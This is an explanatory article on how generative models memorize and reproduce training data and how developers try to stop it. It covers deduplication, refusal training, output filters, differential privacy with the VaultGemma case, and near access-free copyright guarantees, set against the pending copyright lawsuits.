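# Techniques that keep generative models from reproducing their training data, and their limits

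## What it means for a model to reproduce its training data

Generative models produce text, images or other media after training on very large collections of existing work. Most of their output is new, but occasionally a model outputs a passage or picture from its training data, exactly or with small changes. Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe an extreme case in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, wrote out a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book.

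Developers try to keep models from reproducing their training data by removing repeated items from the data, altering the training procedure, training the model to refuse certain requests, or checking its output before the user sees it. It is hard to judge how well these techniques work, partly because "reproducing the training data" can mean several things.

### How models generate text and images

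A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its weights, or parameters, are a large set of numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is after any given text. OpenAI (2026) explains how training sets these numbers in a brief filed on September 4 to defend itself against a copyright suit by book authors. The model receives an excerpt such as "drink red wine with" and assigns probabilities to possible next words, perhaps 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". The training program compares this prediction with the word that actually followed in the source and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. The weights start as random numbers, and after millions of rounds on different excerpts, they yield good predictions for text in general.

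The model uses the same predictions to write text. It computes probabilities for the next token, a decoding rule picks a token, and the program adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some rules always pick the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gives the same answer. Others pick at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" may be followed by "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

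The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, set out. For a prompt p and a continuation of n tokens:

P(y₁…yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

The probability of generating a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of one half, the chance of getting that exact passage is about one in a quadrillion. At 99% per token, it's about 60%. A long passage that comes out word for word is therefore very unlikely to be luck, because the model must heavily favor the right token at nearly every step. Lemley and Cooper show that Llama, given the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", assigns very high probability to each successive token of Rowling's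 text.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which work by removing noise step by step. During training, a program adds a little random noise to each picture, over and over, until only noise remains, and the model learns to undo each step. To make a picture, it starts from fresh noise and applies what it has learned in reverse, with a text caption steering each step. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a model that has trained on cat pictures and can then generate a cat that never existed. (Some newer language models use diffusion as well, as *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains, but models that write one token after another are still the dominant kind.)

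The two sides in the authors' lawsuit stress different parts of the explanation for why a model trained to find general patterns would also retain particular passages. The *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law* (2026) quotes an OpenAI presentation that said the training objective made the company's models "want to regurgitate" their training text. That description is fair, since the objective rewards predicting the next word of the source. OpenAI stresses that it judges this stage of training by how well the model predicts text it has never seen, which rewards general patterns instead.

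However, a model can predict unseen text well and still memorize some of its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) studied models that did about as well on unseen text as on their training text, and still recovered many training passages verbatim. OpenAI says repetition is a major cause of memorization. A model trained on the same much-quoted book passage hundreds of times may treat it like a common idiom, such as "the grass is always greener", because this stage of training doesn't distinguish between the two.

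### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, distinguish memorization from two other terms that people often use interchangeably with it. Memorization is a property of the model. A model has memorized a training item when its weights encode information about that item, so that the model gives it unusually high probability and someone could by some means reconstruct a substantial part of it. For example, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter* before anyone prompted it with the opening.

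Extraction means getting a model to output a memorized item by prompting it. In a 2023 experiment that Cooper and Grimmelmann recount, researchers at Google DeepMind gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". Starting from noise, the model could have produced many different portraits, but it returned a grainier, slightly shifted copy of one photograph from its training data.

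Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs a memorized item, whether or not the user was trying to get it. For example, in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* set an article about New York's taxi industry beside text from OpenAI's GPT-4. Long stretches match, but GPT-4 shortened "signature yellow cabs" to "yellow cabs" and omitted a sentence about Mayor de Blasio. It is unclear from the complaint whether the newspaper was deliberately trying to elicit copies, which would make this extraction as well.

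That question of intent has mattered a good deal to the defense. OpenAI called the *Times*'s examples misuse of its product, and the economist Tyler Cowen joked that one might as well sue a toothpick company, since with sufficiently exact instructions one could "read" any article off the length of a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann persuasively reply that a program that repeats its prompt can also "produce" any article, but only because the user has already supplied it. With a real model, a few words from some works, but not others, bring out hundreds more that the user never typed, so the information needed to produce them has to come from the model's weights.

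A model may reproduce one work much more readily than another. Lemley and Cooper tried their *Harry Potter* procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. The model named characters who were not in the prompt but reproduced none of the prose. This doesn't prove that it had memorized nothing from the book, since a different prompt might have worked. A recognizable output also isn't always a sign of memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann show images of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, which OpenAI's DALL·E 3 generated for a user. The images may raise copyright questions about the character, but they don't copy a training picture, because no such picture existed.

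### How close the copy is, and who could recover it

A verbatim copy matches the original exactly. A near-verbatim copy differs from it by no more than a stated small amount, so using the term requires choosing a measure of difference and a tolerance. Llama's copy of *Harry Potter* matched the reference text at 99.2%, with most of the differences in formatting or American spelling, and a test that accepted only identical text would have missed much of it. Pictures almost never match pixel for pixel, so the Stable Diffusion researchers counted two images as the same when their pixel values differed very little, and accepted that they would overlook many looser copies.

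A match must also be long enough to count as extraction. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. Anyone could write a five-word run such as "two cups on the table" without having seen it before. If the prompt contained the text, even a long match doesn't show that the model memorized it. Cooper and colleagues asked a chat model to repeat passages, and it did so equally well whether or not they came from its training data.

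Definitions of memorization also differ in whether the person prompting the model already has the training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues call a passage discoverably memorized if the model reproduces it for a tester who has the original. The tester typically enters the opening of the passage (the prefix) and checks whether the model supplies the continuation (the suffix). A passage is extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it. At the time, testers with the original text had found far more memorized passages than attackers without it. This may have been because original text makes a far better prompt, or because earlier attackers had extracted plenty of training text but had no way to confirm that it was training text.

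The gap offers little protection for a published novel, because anyone can buy the book and type in its first page. It protects private records more, because an outsider usually doesn't have them. But an outsider may need only one successful attempt. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hacker who can check candidate credit card numbers elsewhere. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95%.

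Copying text that a chatbot fetches from the web is different from reproducing training data. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the parallel suit by news publishers, describes how ChatGPT, when asked what time a museum opens today, can send a search query, receive excerpts from web pages and compose an answer from them. A chatbot could copy a sentence from such a page without having memorized any of it, and removing duplicates from the training data would not affect this kind of copying.

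### Who is harmed

For private individuals, the danger is that a model reveals personal details from a document that nobody expected to become training data. Copyright owners fear that a model will hand out their work for free. Lemley and Cooper count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, though most of these challenge the use of works for training and not the output. (Lemley, a law professor, has represented AI companies in some of them; he reported having no clients as of July 2026.)

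Preventing copying would not resolve all of these complaints. In the authors' suit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs base much of their claim of market harm on new AI-written books that crowd out human ones, even if those books contain no copied sentences. Cooper similarly separates the question of whether a model memorized a work from whether a copy is complete enough to replace a purchase.

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model itself is a copy of works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper explain that if a model does contain a copy, making or downloading the model can infringe copyright unless a defense such as fair use applies. This is true even if the model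 never outputs the work, so blocking the output would not prevent the infringement. They expect American courts to take a functional view and find a copy in the model only where a work is easy to extract.

### Where each technique acts

A developer can intervene when preparing the data, during training, after training, or when the model generates output. OpenAI's brief in the authors' case describes a measure at each stage. The brief is a litigant's own account and covers older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, but it is unusually specific about what a large company did.

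OpenAI began with deduplication, removing repeated or nearly repeated items from the training data. It says it has done this since at least 2019, with GPT-2. For GPT-3 it added "fuzzy" matching to catch near-verbatim repeats, and for later models it also looked for repeated phrases, such as passages that book reviewers often quote.

OpenAI then adjusted the training. The training program avoids repeating an excerpt until it has used the rest of the dataset. OpenAI also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which keeps pushing the weights toward zero. Both discourage a model from relying on the quirks of individual examples. Differential privacy, which provably limits how much one training record can change the probability of any result of training, would also belong at this stage, but OpenAI does not list it among its measures.

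After this main phase, OpenAI trained its models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, as a fail-safe, it added a filter that compares the models' output with a stored set of training passages.

Deduplication and changes to training are meant to keep the model from memorizing text. Refusal training mainly changes how the model responds, and the memorized text may still be in the model. Cooper recounts that researchers recovered newspaper articles from a version of ChatGPT after getting past its safeguards. An output filter doesn't change the weights, and it protects only the service that runs it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run it without a filter.

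OpenAI says its measures are "highly effective", both separately and together. It cites internal evaluations for refusal training, but the brief gives no figure for how much copying any single measure prevents. The authors maintain that the models reproduce their work for users.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

A mathematical proof can establish what holds for every prompt, if the real system meets the proof's assumptions. Training experiments are better at showing causes. Researchers can train similar models with and without duplicates, or plant artificial passages (canaries) in the data and see whether the model memorizes them. The weakness of these experiments is their small scale. Lemley and Cooper warn that one estimate of how much models memorize came from small models trained under conditions quite unlike those of commercial ones.

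Extraction tests show what training text a determined person can get out of a finished model. A valid success proves that the model memorized the passage, but a failure may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt. Only records of ordinary use show how often copied text reaches people who mostly aren't looking for it. A model that has memorized entire books could still copy at a very low rate in those records.

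## What differential privacy proves

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can influence the model. This limit is proved for the training procedure, so it holds whatever prompts people later try.

### The definition

The definition compares two runs of training. One run uses a dataset D, and the other uses a dataset D′ that is the same except for one record. Training involves random choices, so each run could end in many different models, some more probable than others. If these probabilities are nearly the same for D and D′, the finished model can't depend much on that record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the condition like this:

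Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure, and M(D) is the model it produces from D. S is any set of possible models, such as all the models that would complete a certain sentence with a certain phone number. The condition must hold for every S and every such pair of datasets, in either order, whatever the record contains.

The privacy budget ε (epsilon) limits how much the presence of one record can change the probability of any outcome. It can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. This factor is about 7.4 at ε = 2, 148 at ε = 5, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, so a budget of 8 gives a far weaker guarantee than a budget of 2.

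The other number, δ (delta), is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε does not hold. Abadi and colleagues prefer a δ smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that publishes each record with probability δ and otherwise ignores its data still satisfies the definition. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that procedure would publish one person's record on average.

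### How private training works

Ordinary training offers no such guarantee, since nothing limits how far one unusual record can move the weights. Abadi and colleagues changed the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, so that something does. Their version, DP-SGD, repeats the following steps thousands of times:

1. Draw a random batch of records. Each record enters the batch independently, with the same small probability q.
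2. Compute a gradient for each record in the batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights to predict that record better. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g. If its length is greater than a threshold C, scale it down to length C. In symbols, replace g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where the developer chooses σ. Divide the result by the batch size.
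5. Move the weights a small distance in the direction of the result.
6. Add the privacy cost of this step to a running total.

After clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most C. The noise is scaled to C, so it hides a shift of that size. Clipping without noise guarantees no privacy, because someone who knew the rest of the batch could still detect the shift.

Each training update reveals a little about the data, and the sixth step tracks the total. Random sampling keeps the total down because a record outside the batch has no effect on that update. Much of the paper's contribution was a better way to calculate the total. In one example, each batch contains 1% of the data, σ is 4, δ is 10⁻⁵ and training runs for 10,000 updates, so it uses each record about a hundred times. For the same training run, the best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34 and the new method gave ε = 1.26, lowering the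 multiplying factor from about 11,000 to 3.5. A stated ε is only an upper limit on what a model reveals, so better mathematics can lower it without any change to the model.

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training procedure and has the weights, even if the attacker also controls all the other records. It therefore still holds after a developer publishes the weights, unlike the protection an output filter provides.

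### From the definition to extraction

The definition is about models, and extraction is about what comes out of them. A further rule connects the two. If someone computes something from the result of a differentially private procedure, without going back to the data, the guarantee carries over to whatever they compute. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this post-processing invariance. Prompting a model and reading its answer is a computation of this sort, so:

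Pr[attacker gets the secret] ≤ e^ε × Pr[attacker gets it from a model trained without the record] + δ

Suppose that one training record contains a random nine-digit number. With a model that never saw the record, an attacker can only guess, and will be right one time in a billion. Take ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the values that Google guarantees for a language model described below. The attacker's chance is then at most

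7.39 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.11 × 10⁻⁹ = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

or 7.5 in a billion. This covers the whole attack, however cleverly the attacker prompts the model or examines its weights. Querying the model again and again doesn't use up more of the budget, because training is over. It only gives the attacker more guesses. With a thousand guesses, blind luck would succeed one time in a million, and the bound rises to about 7.4 in a million.

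The bound limits only how much the record adds to the attacker's chances, so it guarantees little for secrets that are easy to guess. An attacker who had already narrowed the number down to 100 candidates would have a 1% chance of guessing it if the record were left out of the training data, and up to a 7.4% chance if it were included. The probabilities are also averaged over the randomness of training, so a very unlucky run could still produce a model that readily outputs the number. By the same theorem, at most about 15 runs in a billion would produce a model that gave the number in at least half of its answers to a particular prompt.

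Repetition weakens the guarantee quickly. If the number appears in k records, one can get from the full dataset to one without the number by removing the records one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by another factor of e^ε, so the total budget is kε. If p is the chance of a correct guess without any of the records, the bound becomes

e^(kε) × p + δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))

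With the same ε, δ and nine-digit number, this gives:

| Records that contain the number | Total budget | Bound on the attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 133 million |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 7 | 14 | 1 in 820 |
| 10 | 20 | about 1 in 2 |

A guarantee that a stranger has at most an even chance of obtaining your number gives little protection. The usual textbook rule is weaker. It replaces the second term with k × e^(kε) × δ, which raises the bound for ten records above 1, and such a bound gives no protection because a probability can never exceed 1.

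This doesn't mean that the model will reveal the number half the time. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, points out that the textbook rule applies to any private procedure and so ignores how DP-SGD works. He gives an exact calculation for groups of records, which was needed because a widely used software library reported an infinite ε for any group of nine or more in one fairly ordinary training setup. A calculation like his might well show that ten copies are safer than the table suggests, but a developer who publishes only ε = 2 and the value of δ has not shown this.

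### What counts as one record

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on what the developer treats as one record. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists choices from earlier work that range from a single word to everything one person has written. Small units are convenient because training programs already divide text into short pieces. But if each record is one sentence, the guarantee would hide a password and not much else. Treating all of a person's text as one record is closer to what the inventors of differential privacy intended.

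Brown and colleagues argue that even this isn't enough, because one person's private facts can appear in other people's text. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. If a developer removes everything Alice wrote, her divorce is still in the data. The unit could instead be a whole conversation, but Bob's conversation with Charlie would still mention the divorce. They also found an email in which an employee of the energy company Enron sent a colleague his wife's social security number. She had written nothing in the dataset, so protecting her own records would not have protected the number.

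Brown and colleagues argue that a fact can stay sensitive even when many people mention it, so it doesn't necessarily warrant weaker protection. Their example is the Panama Papers, which more than 300 journalists discussed among themselves for over a year before publishing anything. The secret was as sensitive as ever, but the formal guarantee is worthless when 300 people know it.

Brown and colleagues object to telling users that their secrets are safe, not to the theorem itself. They accept that training with differential privacy is better for users than the same training without it, and that models usually leak less than the proofs allow. But they conclude that developers should train only on text that its authors meant for the public.

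For private facts, they seem to be right. The argument has less force against verbatim copying. Bob's message to Charlie reveals the divorce, but it doesn't repeat Alice's words, and the bound on reproducing her exact message depends on how many records contain that message. Deduplication can reduce that number, whereas it can't find every paraphrase of a secret. Popular texts are a harder case, since song lyrics and famous speeches may appear on thousands of web pages. (Whether a guarantee like this could also settle questions of copyright is a separate dispute.)

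### VaultGemma

Google put this into practice in September 2025 with VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters and public weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) describes it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy at that point, and nobody seems to have released a larger one since. Sinha's June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used it as the example of private training at production scale.

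The company's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where one record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The model was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens as Google's earlier model Gemma 2. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A novel of 100,000 tokens would fill about a hundred sequences, so the guarantee applies to a few pages at a time rather than to the whole book.

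Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to supply it. They add that protecting each person's data as a whole would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom, which is seldom possible with web text.

The same document could enter the training data up to seven times, according to the technical report, because Google deliberately sampled some sources more heavily than others. For most sources the figure was below three. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee, so for a nine-digit number in a document that was included seven times, the bound is the 1 in 820 from the table, before counting any copies on other websites.

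Google took care to meet the assumptions of its proof. The proof assumes that each record enters each batch independently, but developers usually shuffle the data and work through it in order, as Abadi and colleagues admitted doing for efficiency. At first Google also used ordinary batches, but it then switched to a form of sampling that its proof covers.

To test whether the model had memorized anything in practice, Google prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50. No continuation matched the original exactly or differed from it by 10% or less. All the non-private Gemma models in the comparison had memorized a detectable amount.

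Diwan, Wang and Alabi found this result surprising and ran a harder test in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. They objected that a random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which even ordinary models rarely memorize. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size, and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on similar data but is twice as large. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma completed 9.8%.

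Because Google has not released the training data, Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that these passages were in it. Some surely were. In one case the model correctly supplied the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that is effectively random, and it could hardly have done so without having seen it. (They also report that 2 of 200 short prompts brought out details of real people, but say themselves that this isn't calibrated evidence of memorization.)

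The two tests are compatible. Google's guarantee is strong for text that occurs once and very weak for text that occurs ten times, and the measurements follow the same pattern. For often-repeated text, VaultGemma did only about 30% better than comparable models without a guarantee, and differences in size or training data might explain some of the improvement.

### The cost in quality

Private training makes models worse. VaultGemma correctly answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, against 40% for Google's non-private Gemma 3 1B. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, VaultGemma scored 39% and Gemma 3 scored 61%. Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out in 2019 and is somewhat larger, scored 6% on TriviaQA and 48% on HellaSwag. Google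 compares VaultGemma's quality to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

The noise is the main reason. In VaultGemma's training, σ was about 0.61, so the noise on any one weight was smaller than the largest effect a single sequence could have. But across the model's billion weights, the noise added up to a random push about 19,000 times as large as the largest push from one sequence. To outweigh it, Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences. More weights mean more total noise, which fits Sinha and McKenna's advice to train a much smaller model, on much larger batches, than one would without privacy.

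The loss shows up as false statements as well as lower scores. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles, then checked each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training mixture as VaultGemma. GPT-2 scored about the same as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, even though it is older than all of the Wikipedia articles used.

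They also tested how many times a fact must appear in training for a model to learn it. They made up facts about fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in total. These thresholds would not apply to a large model, since the experiment used only thirty facts and noise interferes much more with learning from a small dataset. VaultGemma, for example, learned some trivia at ε = 2.

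Still, the experiment shows a limitation that better engineering can't entirely remove, because the definition treats all records alike. A model that can't learn a phone number from a single web page can't learn the date of an obscure battle from one either. This is a serious drawback for developers who want a chatbot with wide knowledge, and it may be why developers of the leading chatbots don't advertise such guarantees for their main training. A survey, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), adds that DP-SGD is very sensitive to its settings and can amplify existing biases.

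### Private fine-tuning

A less demanding option is to start with an ordinary model and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset such as a hospital's records. The model has already learned the language, so it has less to learn during fine-tuning. However, the guarantee then covers only the smaller dataset. According to Google's technical report, calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security, because fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorized before.

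For the smaller dataset, the protection can be very good in practice. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on data in which they had planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, between 1 and 50 times each. They then prompted each model with the text that came before each address or number. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 64% of the items that appeared 10 times in the data and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. After private fine-tuning at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any item in 9,600 trials, or in ten further attempts per item with random sampling.

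This result is much stronger than the theorem guarantees. At ε = 5, five copies of a nine-digit number are enough to push the bound above 1, and some of these items appeared 50 times. But the researchers tested only particular attacks, and they say stronger ones might succeed. Noise that hides 50 copies of a phone number probably also hides much of the useful data. Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%, where random guessing would give about 33%.

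Noor and colleagues also tried clipping without noise, which barely reduced accuracy. It delayed extraction in some models. Llama reproduced only 39% of the items that appeared 20 times in its training data, but all of those that appeared 50 times. In Gemma 3 1B, clipping raised extraction from 62% to 83% for items with 50 copies. The noise that the proof requires also seems to be necessary in practice.

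A model can also reveal that a record was in its training data without reproducing it. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi et al., 2026) measured how often an attack ranked a record from the fine-tuning data above one from outside it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without differential privacy, the attack was right almost every time, and at ε = 8 it was right about 75% of the time. It did slightly better when the private data resembled the model's original training data (78%) than when it didn't (73%), even though the formal guarantee was the same.

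These percentages may be too high. The attack still scored above 60% at ε = 0.1, where the definition allows at most about 55% if the two groups of records are otherwise alike. So some of the signal must come from something other than memorization, perhaps the design of the attack.

### Private image models

DP-SGD also works for image generators, with one picture as the record. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (Dockhorn, Cao and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to diffusion models, which learn to remove different levels of noise from each picture. This noise is separate from the noise that DP-SGD adds to protect privacy. At each training step, the method applies several noise levels to the same picture and averages the resulting gradients before clipping. The model learns more from the picture, and the privacy guarantee stays the same because clipping limits the averaged gradient to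 the same maximum length as before.

"Differentially Private Diffusion Models" reports that image classifiers trained only on its model's generated pictures did as well on standard benchmarks as classifiers trained with DP-SGD directly on the real pictures. No earlier private generative model had achieved this. A hospital might use such a model to share artificial scans in place of real ones. But the benchmarks are much smaller and simpler than the web-scale collections used to train commercial image generators, so the result doesn't show that a private version of Stable Diffusion would work well.

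Later work has tried to close the gap by starting from an existing model, as with text. *PAC Privacy Preserving Diffusion Models* (2023) credits *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (Ghalebikesabi et al., 2023), among other papers, with improving private image generation through fine-tuning and new model designs. Fine-tuning has the same limit here as for text. A hospital that privately fine-tunes a public image generator protects its scans, but the generator may still reproduce photographs it memorized before the fine-tuning.

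## Proofs aimed at copying, and theorems on when memorization is unavoidable

Differential privacy limits everything a model can learn from one record. Copyright owners need less, because copyright protects an author's wording, not the facts or ideas in a book. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a guarantee that limits only what a model outputs.

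### Near access-freeness

Their guarantee, near access-freeness, compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work in question. For a copyrighted work C, call this model safe_C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, every prompt x and every output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

Adding up all the outputs that are similar enough to C to count as copies gives:

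Pr[p copies C] ≤ 2^k × Pr[safe_C copies C]

The safe model could copy C only by coincidence, which is extremely unlikely for a long passage. The number k, measured in bits, limits how much more likely a copy can be than under the safe model. The limit is a factor of 2 at k = 1, about a thousand at k = 10, and about 10³⁰ at k = 100.

The guarantee permits a model to repeat a poem that a user pastes into the prompt and asks for back, because the safe model would repeat it too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software for the copy.

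Near access-freeness requires no added noise, unlike differential privacy, but it also protects less. A model could store its entire training set in its weights and still satisfy the definition, as long as it never output the works, so the guarantee is of little use once a developer publishes the weights.

### The two-model construction

Training a separate safe model for every work in a dataset would be hopelessly expensive. Vyas and colleagues found a way to manage with two:

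1. Split the training data in half, so that each copyrighted work lies in only one half.
2. Train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. Whichever half contains a work, the other half's model never saw it and can serve as the safe model.
3. For each possible output, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities.
4. Divide these numbers by their total, Z, so that they add up to 1.

The result is a combined model:

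p(y | x) = min{q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)} / Z(x)

In an example based on theirs, models q₁ and q₂ are identical except that q₁ has memorized work A and q₂ has memorized work B. Each outputs its memorized work half the time.

| Output | q₁ | q₂ | Smaller of the two | Combined model (Z = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Work B | almost 0 | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
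| Anything else | 50% | 50% | 50% | almost 100% |

Each model copies half the time, but the combined model practically never does. Z measures how much the two models overlap, from 0 if they have no outputs in common to 1 if they always agree. The combined model gives any output at most 1/Z times the probability that the safe model gives it, so k is at most log₂(1/Z), which is 1 bit in this example.

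These minimums are hard to compute over all possible pictures or long texts, so Vyas and colleagues also offer a version that works by rejection. A third model, trained on all the data, generates an output. If this model assigns the output more than 2^k times the probability that either half's model assigns it, the system discards the output and tries again. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, after adding enough copies of two pictures to make up 2% of the data. The ordinary model reproduced both. With k set to 500, the system rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures was a copy.

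### When the bound is useful

A k of 500 still keeps the chance of copying a particular CIFAR-10 picture negligible, even though it allows copying to be 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, times as likely as under the safe model. Such a picture contains roughly 7,680 bits of information, so the safe model would produce a particular one with probability around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. Multiplying that by 2⁵⁰⁰ gives a probability below 2⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

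However, this covers only copies that match in every pixel, which image generators almost never make. A recognizable but imperfect copy is much more likely to arise by chance. If the safe model's chance of producing one is above 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Vyas and colleagues do not estimate this chance.

For text, they trained two small language models on separate parts of a web collection and combined them token by token. On average, k was 0.23 bits per token, compared with about 3.2 bits of uncertainty about each token. If those averages held throughout a 50-token passage, k would be about 11 and the safe model's chance of producing the passage would be about 2⁻¹⁶¹. The combined model's chance would then be at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁵. The combined model also predicted text slightly better than either model alone.

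The averages obscure how large k becomes in the case that matters, when one model has memorized something and the two models disagree most. Suppose q₁ has memorized a novel and gives its next word a probability of 100%, while q₂ gives that word 10%. The smaller of the two probabilities is 10% for that word and zero for every other word, so after dividing by Z = 0.1, the combined model outputs the memorized word with certainty. If this happens at every token, the combined model reproduces the novel.

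Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proved that the two-model construction can fail in this way for whole works. He describes a training algorithm that stores each work under a summary of its ideas. When the construction is applied to this algorithm, prompting with the summary alone produces the full text, as long as no other work in the data has the same ideas. In his example, a one-sentence description of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* could produce the book. The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because k depends on the prompt and can grow until the bound reaches 1.

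A fixed limit on k for every prompt would prevent this. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does this with one budget, K, for the whole output. Its safe model trains only on permissively licensed text, and a more capable model trains on everything. With a budget of 100 bits and 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token, the chance of copying a 50-token passage would be at most about 4 in 10¹⁹. For a 30-token passage, the same budget would guarantee nothing, since the safe model's own chance of producing it is about 2⁻⁹⁷. A developer must therefore choose K based on the shortest passage worth protecting.

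### Hidden duplicates and repeated requests

The construction also fails if a work is in both halves of the data, because then both models may memorize it. Vyas and colleagues extend their method to works that appear in up to m records by splitting the data into m + 1 parts, at least one of which must lack the work. For song lyrics on a thousand web pages, this could require training 1,001 models, each on about a thousandth of the data. Two models would be enough if all versions of a work were in the same half, but the developer would first have to find every version.

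Some versions of a work look quite different from the original. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince, which Andy Warhol used to make 16 portraits. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce protected elements of the photograph without being trained on the photograph itself. Restricting the safe model to licensed data doesn't entirely solve this, because a licensed adaptation can still lead to unlicensed copying of the original.

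Another weakness of near access-freeness is that it covers only one output at a time. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) point out in *VA3* that even a small chance of copying per request adds up over many requests. This hardly matters if the chance per request really is 1 in 10⁴⁵, but it matters a great deal where the bound is weak.

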